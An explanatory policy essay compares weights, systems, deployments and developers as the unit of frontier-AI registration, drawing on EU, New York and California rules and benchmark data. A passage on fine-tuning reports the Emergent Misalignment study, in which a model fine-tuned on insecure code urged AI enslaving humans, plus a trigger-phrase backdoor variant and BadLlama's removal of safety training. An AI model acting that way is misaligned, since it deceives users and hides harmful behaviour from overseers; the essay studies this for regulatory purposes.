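# Choosing the unit of registration for frontier AI: weights, systems, deployments or developers

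## What a registry entry names, and the four candidates

Registration of frontier AI is a legal duty to tell a government authority about the most capable AI models or the companies behind them. Whoever sets up a register has to choose a *unit of registration*, which is what each entry stands for. It could be the files that hold a trained model, the complete product that a company builds around those files, one running service, or the company itself. The choice determines how many entries a company files and what an official finds when looking one up.

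### Registration, licences and disclosure

Gillian Hadfield's *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) defines registration as a formal requirement that a person, a piece of property or a type of good be known to a government agency in order to take part legally in a jurisdiction. In her examples, a business registers with the state and names an agent and an address where a plaintiff can serve court papers. A car owner registers the car, which carries a unique vehicle identification number. Firms that make, distribute or import medical devices register both themselves and the specific devices they sell with the US Food and Drug Administration. These registers use different units. Two identical cars get two entries in the vehicle register, a company that owns a thousand cars has one entry in the company register, and the device regulator keeps entries for both firms and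 products.

Under the AI registry that Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed in 2023, a developer would tell the government how large a model is, what data went into it, what tests the developer has run and what the developer knows about the model's capabilities and risks. The state could punish a false or incomplete filing, but the developer would not have to meet a standard to register, as an applicant for a licence does.

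In practice, registration can come close to licensing. Hadfield also wants commercial buyers to check that a model has a valid registration, perhaps every time they call it, so that a government could quickly take a dangerous model out of use by suspending its registration. Registration would then work rather like a licence that everyone gets automatically and the state can take away. The choice of unit would also matter more, because a suspension can only switch off whatever the entry names.

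Registration also differs from public disclosure. Hadfield would keep filings confidential to the government, much as tax returns are, because the aim is for officials to understand what exists. Legislators can combine the two, as New York has. The state has opened a register of large developers ahead of a deadline of 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Under the RAISE Act's amended text (New York State Senate, 2026), the state will publish the list of developers that have filed but withhold their contact details, and safety incident reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

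### From the weight files to the answer

The easiest way to tell the four candidate units apart is to follow one request. Suppose someone opens a chat app and asks for help with some code.

The answer depends first on the *weights*, the numbers in a neural network that training has adjusted. A large model has billions or trillions of them, stored in files that anyone with access can copy. To respond to a request, a computer converts it into a sequence of numbers, combines those with the weights through a long series of additions and multiplications, and converts the result back into text. The weights stay fixed during this process. Developers usually produce more than one version of a model's weights. *Fine-tuning* is further training that changes the weights of an existing model. *Quantisation* stores the same weights at lower numerical precision, which makes a smaller file that behaves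 similarly, but not identically, to the original.

A *system* is the weights together with the software through which people use them. This software adds standing instructions, earlier messages and files to the user's input, and may connect the model to tools such as web search. Some of it, known as *scaffolding*, lets a model plan, keep notes or run in many copies. The software also includes filters that check what goes in and what comes out.

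Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for users of the company's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 models, describes one such system. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems trained to detect misuse, check every request and everything else the model reads, including search results and files, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. If the coding question looks like offensive hacking, the software re-runs it on another model, Claude Opus 4.8, and labels the answer with that model's name. Flagged biology questions go to Opus 5. The user is still using the same product, but a different set of weights produced the answer. When customers connect their own software to the model, a blocked request just stops unless they have set up a fallback.

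One set of weights can also sit behind two systems. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers a second product, Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. In Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, Mythos 5 did far better than Opus 4.8, whereas Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers kept handing the work over to that model. The arrangement was still in place in November 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the newer pair as one underlying model too. Evaluators can therefore learn little about what the weights can do by testing Fable, or about what an ordinary user can get out of Fable by testing the bare weights.

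A system becomes a *deployment* when one operator runs it for a given set of users. The same system can have many deployments, and these can come to differ. On 6 August 2026, Anthropic updated its biology classifier in its own apps and on its own platform, with the versions sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow. Until they did, two customers of Fable 5 could get different filters depending on where they had bought it. A company that runs a system only for its own staff also has a deployment, though legal definitions can be narrower. Under New York's act, to "deploy" a frontier model means to make it available to a third party. This excludes internal use, although other provisions of the act cover it.

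The fourth candidate is the *developer*, the company (with its affiliates) that trains the model. New York's definition covers anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model. EU law instead uses the term "provider" for the party that places the model on the market, which may not be the company that trained it.

Statutes do not always distinguish these four units. The New York State Senate text defines a model weight, a model, deployment and a developer, but not a system. Its definition of an AI model begins "an engineered or machine-based system", which could describe either the network alone or the whole product. This ambiguity may do little harm in a law whose register lists companies, but an official who had to count models would need to resolve it first.

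### Trigger, entry and duty-holder

People who disagree about what to register are often answering different questions: what brings something under the duty to register (the *trigger*), what the *entry* names, and who has to file, report and pay any penalties (the *duty-holder*). With cars, the trigger is use on public roads, the entry names the individual car, and the duty-holder is the owner.

New York requires developers to register if they have trained a model using more than a set amount of computing and if they and their affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous year. The entry they file describes the company, giving its names, addresses, owners and contacts. Reports of critical safety incidents, which are due within 72 hours, concern the developer's individual frontier models.

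*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of California's governor, sorts the possible triggers into four kinds: the developer (number of employees, say), the cost of making the model (including the computing it took), the model itself (its score on a test of finding software flaws) and its impact (how many businesses use it). All four are ways of deciding who is in scope, and they leave the unit of registration open. A legislature could use the number of users to select companies, or a test score to select deployments.

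Bommasani and colleagues advise against triggers based on generic company size. A small firm can build a very influential model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did, and a size rule would also catch huge companies in other industries that are only trying AI out. This is a good argument against using company size to decide who must register, but it doesn't affect whether the entry should name a company. New York partly meets the objection by combining revenue and computing. A supermarket chain with no frontier model is not covered, but a small developer of a very capable model still has no duty to register there.

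Trigger and unit partly depend on each other, though, because of timing. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, but can test the model only once it exists and count its users only after release. A government that wants an entry before training is finished therefore cannot use test scores or user numbers as the trigger, or use finished weights, systems or deployments as the unit, because none exist yet. It can register the company or the company's plan at that point.

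### Training compute and the 10^26 line

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The usual measure is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. For the most common kind of language model, engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens of training text)

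A token is a word or a piece of a word. A model with one trillion weights, trained on 17 trillion tokens, comes to about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or roughly 1.02 × 10^26 operations. That is just over the line at which both California and New York now call a model a *frontier model*. (The rule assumes that every weight takes part in processing every token. In many recent models only a fraction do, and then only that fraction counts.)

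*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* traces the history of the 10^26 threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used it as a placeholder until the Department of Commerce could write its own technical definition, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, adopted the 10^26 figure, and its final version also required a cost of more than $100 million. The Trump administration has since repealed the order, but the figure is still used. The EU's threshold is lower, at 10^25. Models above it are presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and the European Commission can also designate models below it.

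Legislators like compute because a developer can measure it and can tell in advance whether a planned model will be covered. Capability also tends to rise with it. But compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and either link can weaken. Better algorithms give the same capability for less compute, so over time more capable models fall below a fixed threshold. Bommasani and colleagues add that developers now put more of their computing into running a model than they used to, which a count of training operations misses. They conclude that compute works best as an easy first filter for deciding who deserves a closer look. That seems right, and a registry that uses compute this way doesn't have to name whatever crossed the threshold in its entries.

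The operation count affects the unit only when a model is fine-tuned. The New York definition adds the operations used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material changes to the original total. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a base model and another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. Neither step reaches the threshold alone, but the sum is 1.1 × 10^26, so only the later version is a frontier model. Under the final version of SB 1047, by contrast, a fine-tuned version of a covered model became a covered model in its own right only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A register of weights would need a rule like these to decide when a changed file is a new entry.

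### One company, four counts

An invented example makes the four units easier to compare. Firm A has revenue well above $500 million. It trains base weights with more than 10^26 operations, fine-tunes them, and then makes a quantised copy of the fine-tuned version. It uses the fine-tuned version to build a chat assistant and a coding agent, which is a system that writes and runs code over many steps. Firm A offers both to the public and also runs the coding agent internally for its engineers. It licenses the assistant to Reseller B, which serves it from the fine-tuned weights, and to Reseller C, which serves it from the quantised copy because that is cheaper to run.

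| Unit of registration | Entries | What they name |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 3 | Base weights; fine-tuned version; quantised copy |
| System | 2 | Chat assistant; coding agent |
| Deployment | 5 | Firm A's public assistant; its public coding agent; its internal coding agent; the assistant at Reseller B; the assistant at Reseller C |
| Developer | 1 | Firm A |

Some of these numbers depend on conventions. There are two systems if the assistant at Reseller C counts as the same system as the others, although it runs on a different file. A strict registrar who defines a system to include its exact weights would count three. The base weights have their own entry only in a register of weights, because nobody serves them to anyone. The internal coding agent has its own entry only in a register of deployments.

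The counts also grow for different reasons. If Firm A signs ten more resellers, a register of deployments gains ten entries and the other three registers do not change. If Firm A fine-tunes the model every week, a register of weights could gain fifty-two entries in a year. A register of developers has one entry for Firm A, whatever it builds.

Which count is useful depends on what officials do with the register, and each count can be tested against three uses. An *audit* checks whether what is running matches its entry and behaves as the filing claims. *Incident tracing* starts from a harmful event and works back to an entry and to someone answerable for it. The only record of the event may be one chat log from Reseller C. *Enforcement* means ordering a halt or a repair, or imposing a fine, so the entry must lead officials to whoever can carry out the order and to every copy the order is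 meant to cover.

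## Registering model weights

Weights seem the easiest of the four candidates to register because they are a definite set of files that stays the same when copied. The published proposals, however, are for registering a "model", and developers keep changing their models after the first entry, so much depends on the rule for when changed weights need a new filing.

### What developers would file

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) appeared four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. It proposes a registration threshold slightly above that model's capabilities, and suggests defining the threshold by both capabilities and size, such as the number of weights or the training compute. Developers would confidentially report a model's size, data, capabilities and training method. The minimum penalty for an inadequate or deceptive filing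 would be removal from the register. In the US, a secure office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the register at first.

The developer would keep the weights and the training data. This is sensible because the 2023 proposal already expects hackers to go after the descriptions, and a government store of the most capable models would be a far more attractive target. But officials would then hold only a description. If someone found a set of weights on an unknown server, officials could not tell from a stated size and a list of capabilities whether they were the registered ones. A *cryptographic hash* would help. This is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same code, and nobody can rebuild the file from it. A developer could file a hash without handing over any weights, though the list in the 2023 proposal does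 not include one.

In her 2026 restatement, Hadfield breaks size down into training compute, the quantity of training data and the number of weights. She explains that the threshold marks the point where the government no longer knows what exists, not an estimate of where the danger starts, so she expects it to move as the technology does. Since the law would not require any tests, a developer that never tested whether its model could help with biological weapons would have nothing to report on the subject, and its entry could look safer than a more careful rival's.

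The most detailed design comes from McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, a report that Hadfield co-wrote. They give an example of a threshold with four tests, and a model that meets any one of them would need an entry:

- at least 10^26 operations in training;
- at least 10^14 tokens of training data;
- at least 10^12 active parameters, meaning weights that take part in a typical calculation;
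- at least 10^23 operations, if the model's training data is mainly about a high-risk field or the model has shown that it makes harm in that field easier. The fields are nuclear technology, chemical weapons, biology, cyberattacks, and autonomous replication and self-improvement.

The authors chose these numbers to exclude every model deployed before January 2024. The first three tests are proxies for capability, which the authors would rather measure directly, but they thought nobody could yet do so well enough. Using several proxies catches models that combine compute, size and training data in different proportions. The model in the earlier example, with a trillion weights and 17 trillion tokens, meets the compute and size tests but has only about a sixth of the training data that the second test requires.

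A filing under this design would run to several pages. It would list the company, the model family's trade name, and each version's unique name and status (on the market or recalled). The developer would state the licence and which components anyone can download, and report the number of weights, total and active, to within 10%. It would also report the training compute, including later training, to within 10% of what an independent assessor would find. The remaining fields would cover the architecture in outline, the hardware, security, any evaluation results, the model's functions and how the developer monitors it after release. McKernon and colleagues would keep the register "pragmatically confidential and secure".

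They are more cautious about training data than Hadfield, who in 2026 wants its sources disclosed. Their summary also lists provenance, but their detailed recommendation is to start with the amount of data (to within 5%) and its type, chosen from a list, and to leave sources and copyright for later. They expect AI companies to resist detailed disclosure because it can expose them to lawsuits and give away a competitive advantage, and they fear that a fight over data would delay the whole register.

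McKernon and colleagues would also have developers register before public deployment, but not before training. An early filing can't include test results or the compute used for fine-tuning, and developers train many models that they never release. They accept that a model can do harm before release, for instance if someone steals the weights or the developer loses control of the model during testing, and they would eventually like governments to know more about models in development. Until then, a model used only inside the company that trained it would not be registered, however capable it was.

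### The EU's duty to notify

The EU's AI Act already requires providers to report some individual models. The Act defines a *general-purpose AI model* as one that can competently do a wide range of tasks and that companies can build into many different products. It classifies the most advanced of these as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, and presumes that any model above the 10^25 threshold belongs to this class. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will.

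That second condition makes the deadline much earlier. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should estimate their compute before the main training run begins, because they have to reserve the chips in advance anyway. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. The Commission can therefore learn of a model before its weights exist, whereas a model would enter McKernon and colleagues' register shortly before the public learns of it. The guidelines are not binding, as only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

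The notification itself is thin. The provider gives the compute to two significant figures (2.3 × 10^25, for example) and describes how it arrived at the number. One of the two methods that the Commission describes starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second per chip × average share of that peak achieved

Suppose a developer runs 20,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip has a peak of 10^15 operations per second and averages 40% of that. The total is 20,000 × 7.8 million × 10^15 × 0.4, or about 6.2 × 10^25 operations, so the developer would have to notify.

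Providers may argue in the notification that their model is an exception. They bear the burden of proof, and can submit benchmark results or forecasts to show that the model won't match the most advanced ones. The Commission does not accept a provider's safeguards as grounds for an exception, because it considers them a way to manage the model's systemic risks, which remain. The EU duty therefore applies fairly strictly to the model itself, and two products that differ only in their filters, like Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, would share one classification.

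Officials receive most of what they would want to know about the model separately. According to the European Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers use a confidential platform called EU SEND to submit notifications and report serious incidents. Companies that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice also use it to submit a safety framework and a report on each model.

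### When changed weights become a new model

The strictest rule would make each distinct file a new entry. Applying it would take no judgement, because an official would only have to compare hashes. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so every quantised copy and every intermediate version saved during training would count as a new entry. The rule would also be easy to evade. Someone could slightly change one weight out of a trillion, with no noticeable effect on the model's behaviour, and the resulting file would match nothing in the register.

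McKernon and colleagues reject this approach because it would burden everyone involved. They note that OpenAI's GPT-3 was a group of eight models when the company published it, and that by 2024 at least fifty models could be called GPT-3. They borrow a solution from the US Food and Drug Administration, which lets a company register medicines together if they have the same active ingredient and differ only in dose. A developer would register a *family* of models and make a complete filing only for the most capable member. A new version would need a complete filing if it exceeded that member by about 20% in number of weights, total training compute or amount of training data, or by a similar margin on a test of a dangerous capability. The developer would report only the name of any other version. Developers would have to confirm or update every entry twice a year, and a version released more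 than two years after the first registration would start a new family.

Companies would be tempted to register all their models as one family. The proposal discourages this by holding every member to the requirements for the most capable one, and by allowing only models with the same security and openness to share a family. But the 20% rule leaves a gap if each new version becomes the baseline for the next. A developer could then increase compute by 15% five times in a row, roughly doubling the original amount, without making a second complete filing. Measuring each increase from the last complete filing would fix this.

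The European Commission uses a broader idea of what one model is. It acknowledges that distillation (training one model on another's outputs), quantisation and merging make it hard to say where a model begins and ends. It treats a model's *lifecycle* as starting with the large pre-training run that gives the model its general abilities. Whatever the provider turns the model into after that, before or after release, counts as the same model. The provider has to keep the documentation up to date and continue assessing the risks, but it doesn't have to notify the changed version as a new model.

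A different rule applies when someone other than the original provider changes the weights. A *downstream modifier* becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, the draft already had this threshold, and the final text made explicit that the original provider is exempt from it. The same change to the same weights can therefore create a new model or not, depending on who makes it. This makes sense as a way of assigning responsibility, though it would be an odd way to classify files, because the original provider already answers for the model and the rule determines when someone else must too.

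The one-third threshold is very high. For an original model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, it is 2 × 10^25 operations, which would take a modifier about a month on the same 20,000 chips as in the hardware example. The Commission sets the threshold relative to the original because a given amount of extra training takes more compute on a larger model. If the modifier keeps the architecture, compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the modifier meets the threshold if it trains on more than about a third as much data as the original developer did. For a model trained on 17 trillion tokens, that is nearly six trillion more. The Commission says that few modifications currently meet the threshold, which it calls "primarily forward-looking".

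Modifiers often don't know how much compute was used to train the original model, since many developers keep it secret. If a modifier can't be expected to know the amount and can't estimate it, the cutoff becomes a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

This fallback can change whether a company counts as a provider. If a company uses 10^25 operations to modify the model from the example and knows that the original took 6 × 10^25, it is at half the limit and has no duties as a provider. If it doesn't know, it has used three times the limit, becomes the provider of a new model with systemic risk and must notify the Commission. The fallback is stricter for any original above 10^25, and the difference grows with the original's training compute. A modifier therefore has a good reason to find out how much compute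 the original took, but the original developer has no particular reason to disclose it.

Even a known figure is approximate, because the Commission accepts estimates within 30%. If a provider reports 6 × 10^25, the true number could be anywhere from 4.2 to 7.8 × 10^25, so the one-third threshold could be anywhere from 1.4 to 2.6 × 10^25. As written, the test also applies to each modification separately, so two companies could each add a quarter of the original compute, one after the other, and neither would have made a new model.

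It isn't clear whether the Commission revised these rules in 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from July, dates the guidelines to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another. But the content it describes matches the text the Commission issued on 18 July 2025, so at least one of the dates may be a slip. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* summarises answers to frequent questions published by the Commission's AI Office. According to that summary, a modifier's obligations depend on the level of modification and on who has operational control of the result. This is consistent with the 2025 guidelines, in which control over the weights is an important factor in deciding who has made a change. If a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's interface and never receives the weights, the developer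 may count as the modifier.

For modified models, California and New York use a qualitative standard where the EU uses a fraction of compute. California's SB 53, the state's 2025 transparency law for frontier developers, and New York's RAISE Act both require developers to publish information about a model when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The phrase could cover a change that takes little compute but has serious effects, which a compute rule would miss. But the developer decides, at least at first, what is substantial, and two developers could reasonably disagree about the same change.

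### The four rules applied to Firm A

Firm A, the invented company from the previous section, has base weights, a fine-tuned version and a quantised copy of that version. Only the last two are in public use.

| Rule | What requires a new entry or report | Result for Firm A |
|---|---|---|
| Exact file | Any change to the file | 3 entries |
| Model family (McKernon and colleagues) | About 20% more weights, compute, data or dangerous capability | 1 family, with 1 complete filing and 1 extra name |
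| EU lifecycle | A new large pre-training run | 1 notified model |
| California and New York | A new or "substantially modified" frontier model | 1 published report, possibly 2 |

The family register omits the base weights because Firm A never deploys them. The quantised copy only has to be listed there by name, since it has the same number of weights, the same training and similar capabilities as the model it was copied from. Whether it needs a report in California or New York depends on how much the lower precision affects its behaviour, which Firm A would have to test.

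Firm A's weekly fine-tuning would add 52 entries a year under the exact-file rule. Under the family rule, it would add at most 52 names a year and probably no complete filings. The EU count would stay at one. Under the state laws, Firm A would have to decide each week whether the latest change is substantial.

Suppose that Firm A used 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train its base weights and gives Reseller B a copy to adapt. Reseller B becomes the provider of a new model in the EU if its modification uses more than 4 × 10^25 operations, four times the amount that would put a model built from scratch in the systemic-risk class. If Firm A has never disclosed its figure and Reseller B can't estimate it, the threshold falls to a twelfth of that, 3.3 × 10^24. Above the threshold, Reseller B would have to document only its own modification and the data used for it, but it would also take on the risk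 assessment and security duties that apply to the most advanced models. Below the threshold, the change would not appear in the EU's list of notified models.

### Small changes to the weights, large changes in behaviour

The one-third rule is based on the expectation that heavy retraining changes a model significantly, which is surely right. But the rule works as a filter only if light retraining usually doesn't, and there is good evidence against this.

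Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known case in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without disclosing it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions they had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving malicious advice. The original GPT-4o gave none. Hadfield cites the fine-tuned model's suggestion that a user unhappy with a spouse should hire a hitman as an example of behaviour that nobody could have predicted from the training data.

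In the control groups, models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned. Models trained on the same insecure code also did not become misaligned when the user in the training examples asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. Insecure code alone therefore can't explain the result. In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when a trigger phrase was present, and the resulting model was misaligned only when the prompt contained that phrase. An official comparing that model with its registered parent could run many ordinary tests and find no difference.

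Such a fine-tune falls far below the EU's threshold of one third. If each example is 500 tokens long, 6,000 of them come to three million tokens, or about one six-millionth of the 17 trillion tokens used to train the original. Lowering the threshold is not a plausible fix, because one low enough to catch this fine-tune would catch practically every other fine-tune too.

The 20% figure comes from questions chosen to bring the behaviour out, so it doesn't measure how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. The change in behaviour is a problem for a register even without a precise rate. McKernon and colleagues describe another case, BadLlama, in which researchers used a little fine-tuning to remove the harmlessness training from Llama 2, whose weights Meta had released. McKernon and colleagues' family rule could in principle catch this, since it includes tests of dangerous capabilities,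 and a model that no longer refuses would do better on some of those. The rule would be less likely to catch the insecure-code model, which behaves worse than its parent but is no more capable.

It matters who did the fine-tuning. If Firm A trains its own model into this state, the EU's lifecycle rule still makes it responsible for assessing the risks, even though it submits no new notification. If Reseller B or a hobbyist with downloaded weights does it, the entry still describes the original behaviour and nobody has a duty to correct it.

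One response would be to register far more descendants. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), by Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg, gives an idea of what that would involve. It analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, and used the links between fine-tuned models and their parents to draw family trees. The trees varied widely in size and shape, and some were sprawling. Judging by their metadata and uploaders' descriptions, models in the same family resembled each other, but two models fine-tuned from the same parent tended to resemble each other more than either resembled the parent. This is a problem for a register in which the parent's entry is supposed to describe the models fine-tuned from it as well.

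The descriptions also got shorter and more standardised further down the trees, with more text from templates or generated by software. Licences drifted towards more permissive terms, often in breach of the parent's licence. If people who publish derived models don't reliably carry over the licence, a registrar can't expect them to report their compute either. Most of the 1.86 million models are far too small to belong on a frontier register, so the total overstates the registrar's workload, which depends on how many descendants each open frontier model has. The registrar could reasonably record each descendant's link to its parent and demand a full filing only where there is some other sign of risk.

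### What the compute count includes

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), object to using training compute as a trigger and prefer to start from the company. Their objections matter for a register of models even if one disagrees with that conclusion, because the EU uses compute to decide both which models need an entry and when a modified model is a new one.

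Two of the objections concern which operations to count. Developers increasingly train on synthetic data, which is text that another model has written, and it isn't obvious whether the total should include the operations used to produce that text. Developers may also stop a training run and restart it, and it isn't obvious whether to count the abandoned part.

The European Commission's rules for counting compute deal with much of this. Providers should generally count all the compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. That includes compute used to generate synthetic data that isn't public, even if the provider discards some of the data. A provider that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten counts the compute for all 100. When a provider merges several sets of weights, or starts training from an existing set, the compute used to produce those weights counts too. Providers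 can leave out compute used for evaluations and safety testing, for failed experiments that only inform the researchers, and for training a parent model whose outputs they use for distillation.

Under these rules, if a developer restarts a run from a saved copy of the weights, the operations that produced the copy count, because the final model depends on them. The work that the developer did after saving the copy and then discarded probably does not count.

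Synthetic data is a harder case. For example, a developer might use a model with a trillion weights to write two trillion tokens, then train a model with 50 billion weights on them. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per weight, and training on one takes about 6. Writing the data therefore takes 2 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^12, or 4 × 10^24 operations, and training the small model takes 6 × 5 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^12, or 6 × 10^23. The total of 4.6 × 10^24 is less than half the EU threshold.

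If the developer instead keeps only the best tenth of what the large model writes, the model must generate ten times as much text to yield the same two trillion tokens. The total rises to about 4 × 10^25, which puts the small model well over the threshold. If the developer then makes all that synthetic data public, the compute used to generate it no longer counts and the total falls to 6 × 10^23, though the small model is unchanged. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because other developers may be unable to tell synthetic text on the internet from human text, but a company that knows where its own data came from doesn't have that problem. It would make sense to limit the exemption to data that the developer did not generate.

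Choices like these can also affect safety work. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Stephen Casper, Luke Bailey and Tim Schreier, 2025) argues that accounting standards should leave little room for gaming, avoid discouraging companies from reducing risks, and work the same way across companies and countries. Leaving evaluations and safety testing out of the accounting serves the second aim, because a developer just under the threshold would otherwise have a reason to test less.

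Ball and Ramakrishnan's other two objections are about what compute doesn't measure, so better accounting can't resolve them. First, developers can train fairly small models to reason through a problem at length and get results that used to require a much bigger training run. Second, a model can often do better if its operator uses more compute on each answer, and a count of training operations leaves that compute out, as Bommasani and colleagues noted. The EU total includes the reinforcement learning that produces a reasoning model, but a small model may still fall far below 10^25.

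A register can deal with this by not relying on compute alone. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. McKernon and colleagues' fourth test would include a model with a thousandth of the usual compute if it had been shown to make cyberattacks easier, for example. Both routes depend on somebody testing the model and noticing that it qualifies, so compute remains useful as a first filter.

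Another question is whether the numbers are true. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports on an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers point out that the most demanding EU obligations rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to develop the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. To check a compute figure, officials would need to know how many chips a company used, for how long and at what share of their peak performance, and they would have to get most of that from the company or from whoever runs its data centres.

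## Registering complete systems

Even a verified compute figure describes only the weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that powerful AI products now combine several models with other software, which increasingly contributes to their capabilities and risks. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) makes a similar criticism of the EU's frontier rules, which cover "models". That term was reasonable when legislators chose it, but systems and agents may become a major source of risk. A register of systems would address this by describing the whole product in each entry, but products have many parts, and some change every week.

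### The parts of a system

An entry would begin with the system's weights and may have to name more than one set. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5 passes some requests to other models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a more awkward case, a puzzle-solving system built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, whose weights anyone can download. One version of the system switches to a different set of weights six hours into its run. An accurate entry would need both sets of weights and the rule for switching between them.

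The *system prompt* is the set of standing instructions that an operator places before every conversation. The model processes them together with the user's message, so one changed sentence can affect every answer. In 2025, an unauthorised edit to the prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok caused a public incident. A registrar could ask for the full text or, if the operator wants to keep it secret, for a hash that would at least reveal when it changed.

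A model can take account of earlier steps only if the software feeds them back in. The software may keep everything, drop the oldest messages, or replace them with a summary. It may also keep notes about a user between conversations. The entry should record these rules for memory but not what is stored, because otherwise each user's saved notes would make their copy count as a separate system.

Tools and permissions determine what a model's output can do. If a model writes a command to delete a customer's records, the command works only if the model has write access to the database. Tools can also make a model more capable. ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs reasoning tests, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a place to run code while it played puzzle games. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model built its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate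 programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

Scaffolding organises a system's work. In Frieder's system for an older set of puzzles, several agents write and test programs in separate workspaces, then a refiner inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Removing the refiner would leave the weights unchanged but would probably let more mistakes through.

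Two companies could run identical weights and only one of them be within the law, because a system's legality can depend on safeguards outside the weights. EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans supplying AI systems designed to generate sexual images of people without their consent. It also bans supplying systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. The safeguards it mentions include data cleaning and refusal training, which shape the weights, as well as prompt design, content filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection, which can be added without changing them.

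The last item is the *inference budget*, the amount of computing the system may use on each task. An operator can raise it by letting a model reason longer before answering or try a problem several times, which often improves the results.

### Measurements of the same model in different surroundings

ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 benchmark provides some of the clearest evidence of how much this matters. Its turn-based games come without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize runs models in two kinds of scaffolding, which it calls *harnesses*. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The "provider adapter" uses the developer's own features for managing memory. For OpenAI's models, it preserves the hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations (*compaction*).

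*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness. The gap was larger for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 97.5% and 49.8%. ARC Prize has published more detail for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which it ran at six levels of reasoning effort in each harness. The runs with the adapter cost less at every level, ranging from $17,332 to $23,457 each, compared with $26,098 to $49,791 with the standard harness.

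| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Raising reasoning effort from low to maximum adds 45 points to the score in the standard harness, but less than one point with the adapter. An official who learned that a company had raised its inference budget therefore couldn't predict the effect without also knowing how the system handles memory. More effort can also lower the score, since the model did better in the standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort. These results are a good reason to register the combination of parts and not just file a separate notice about each one.

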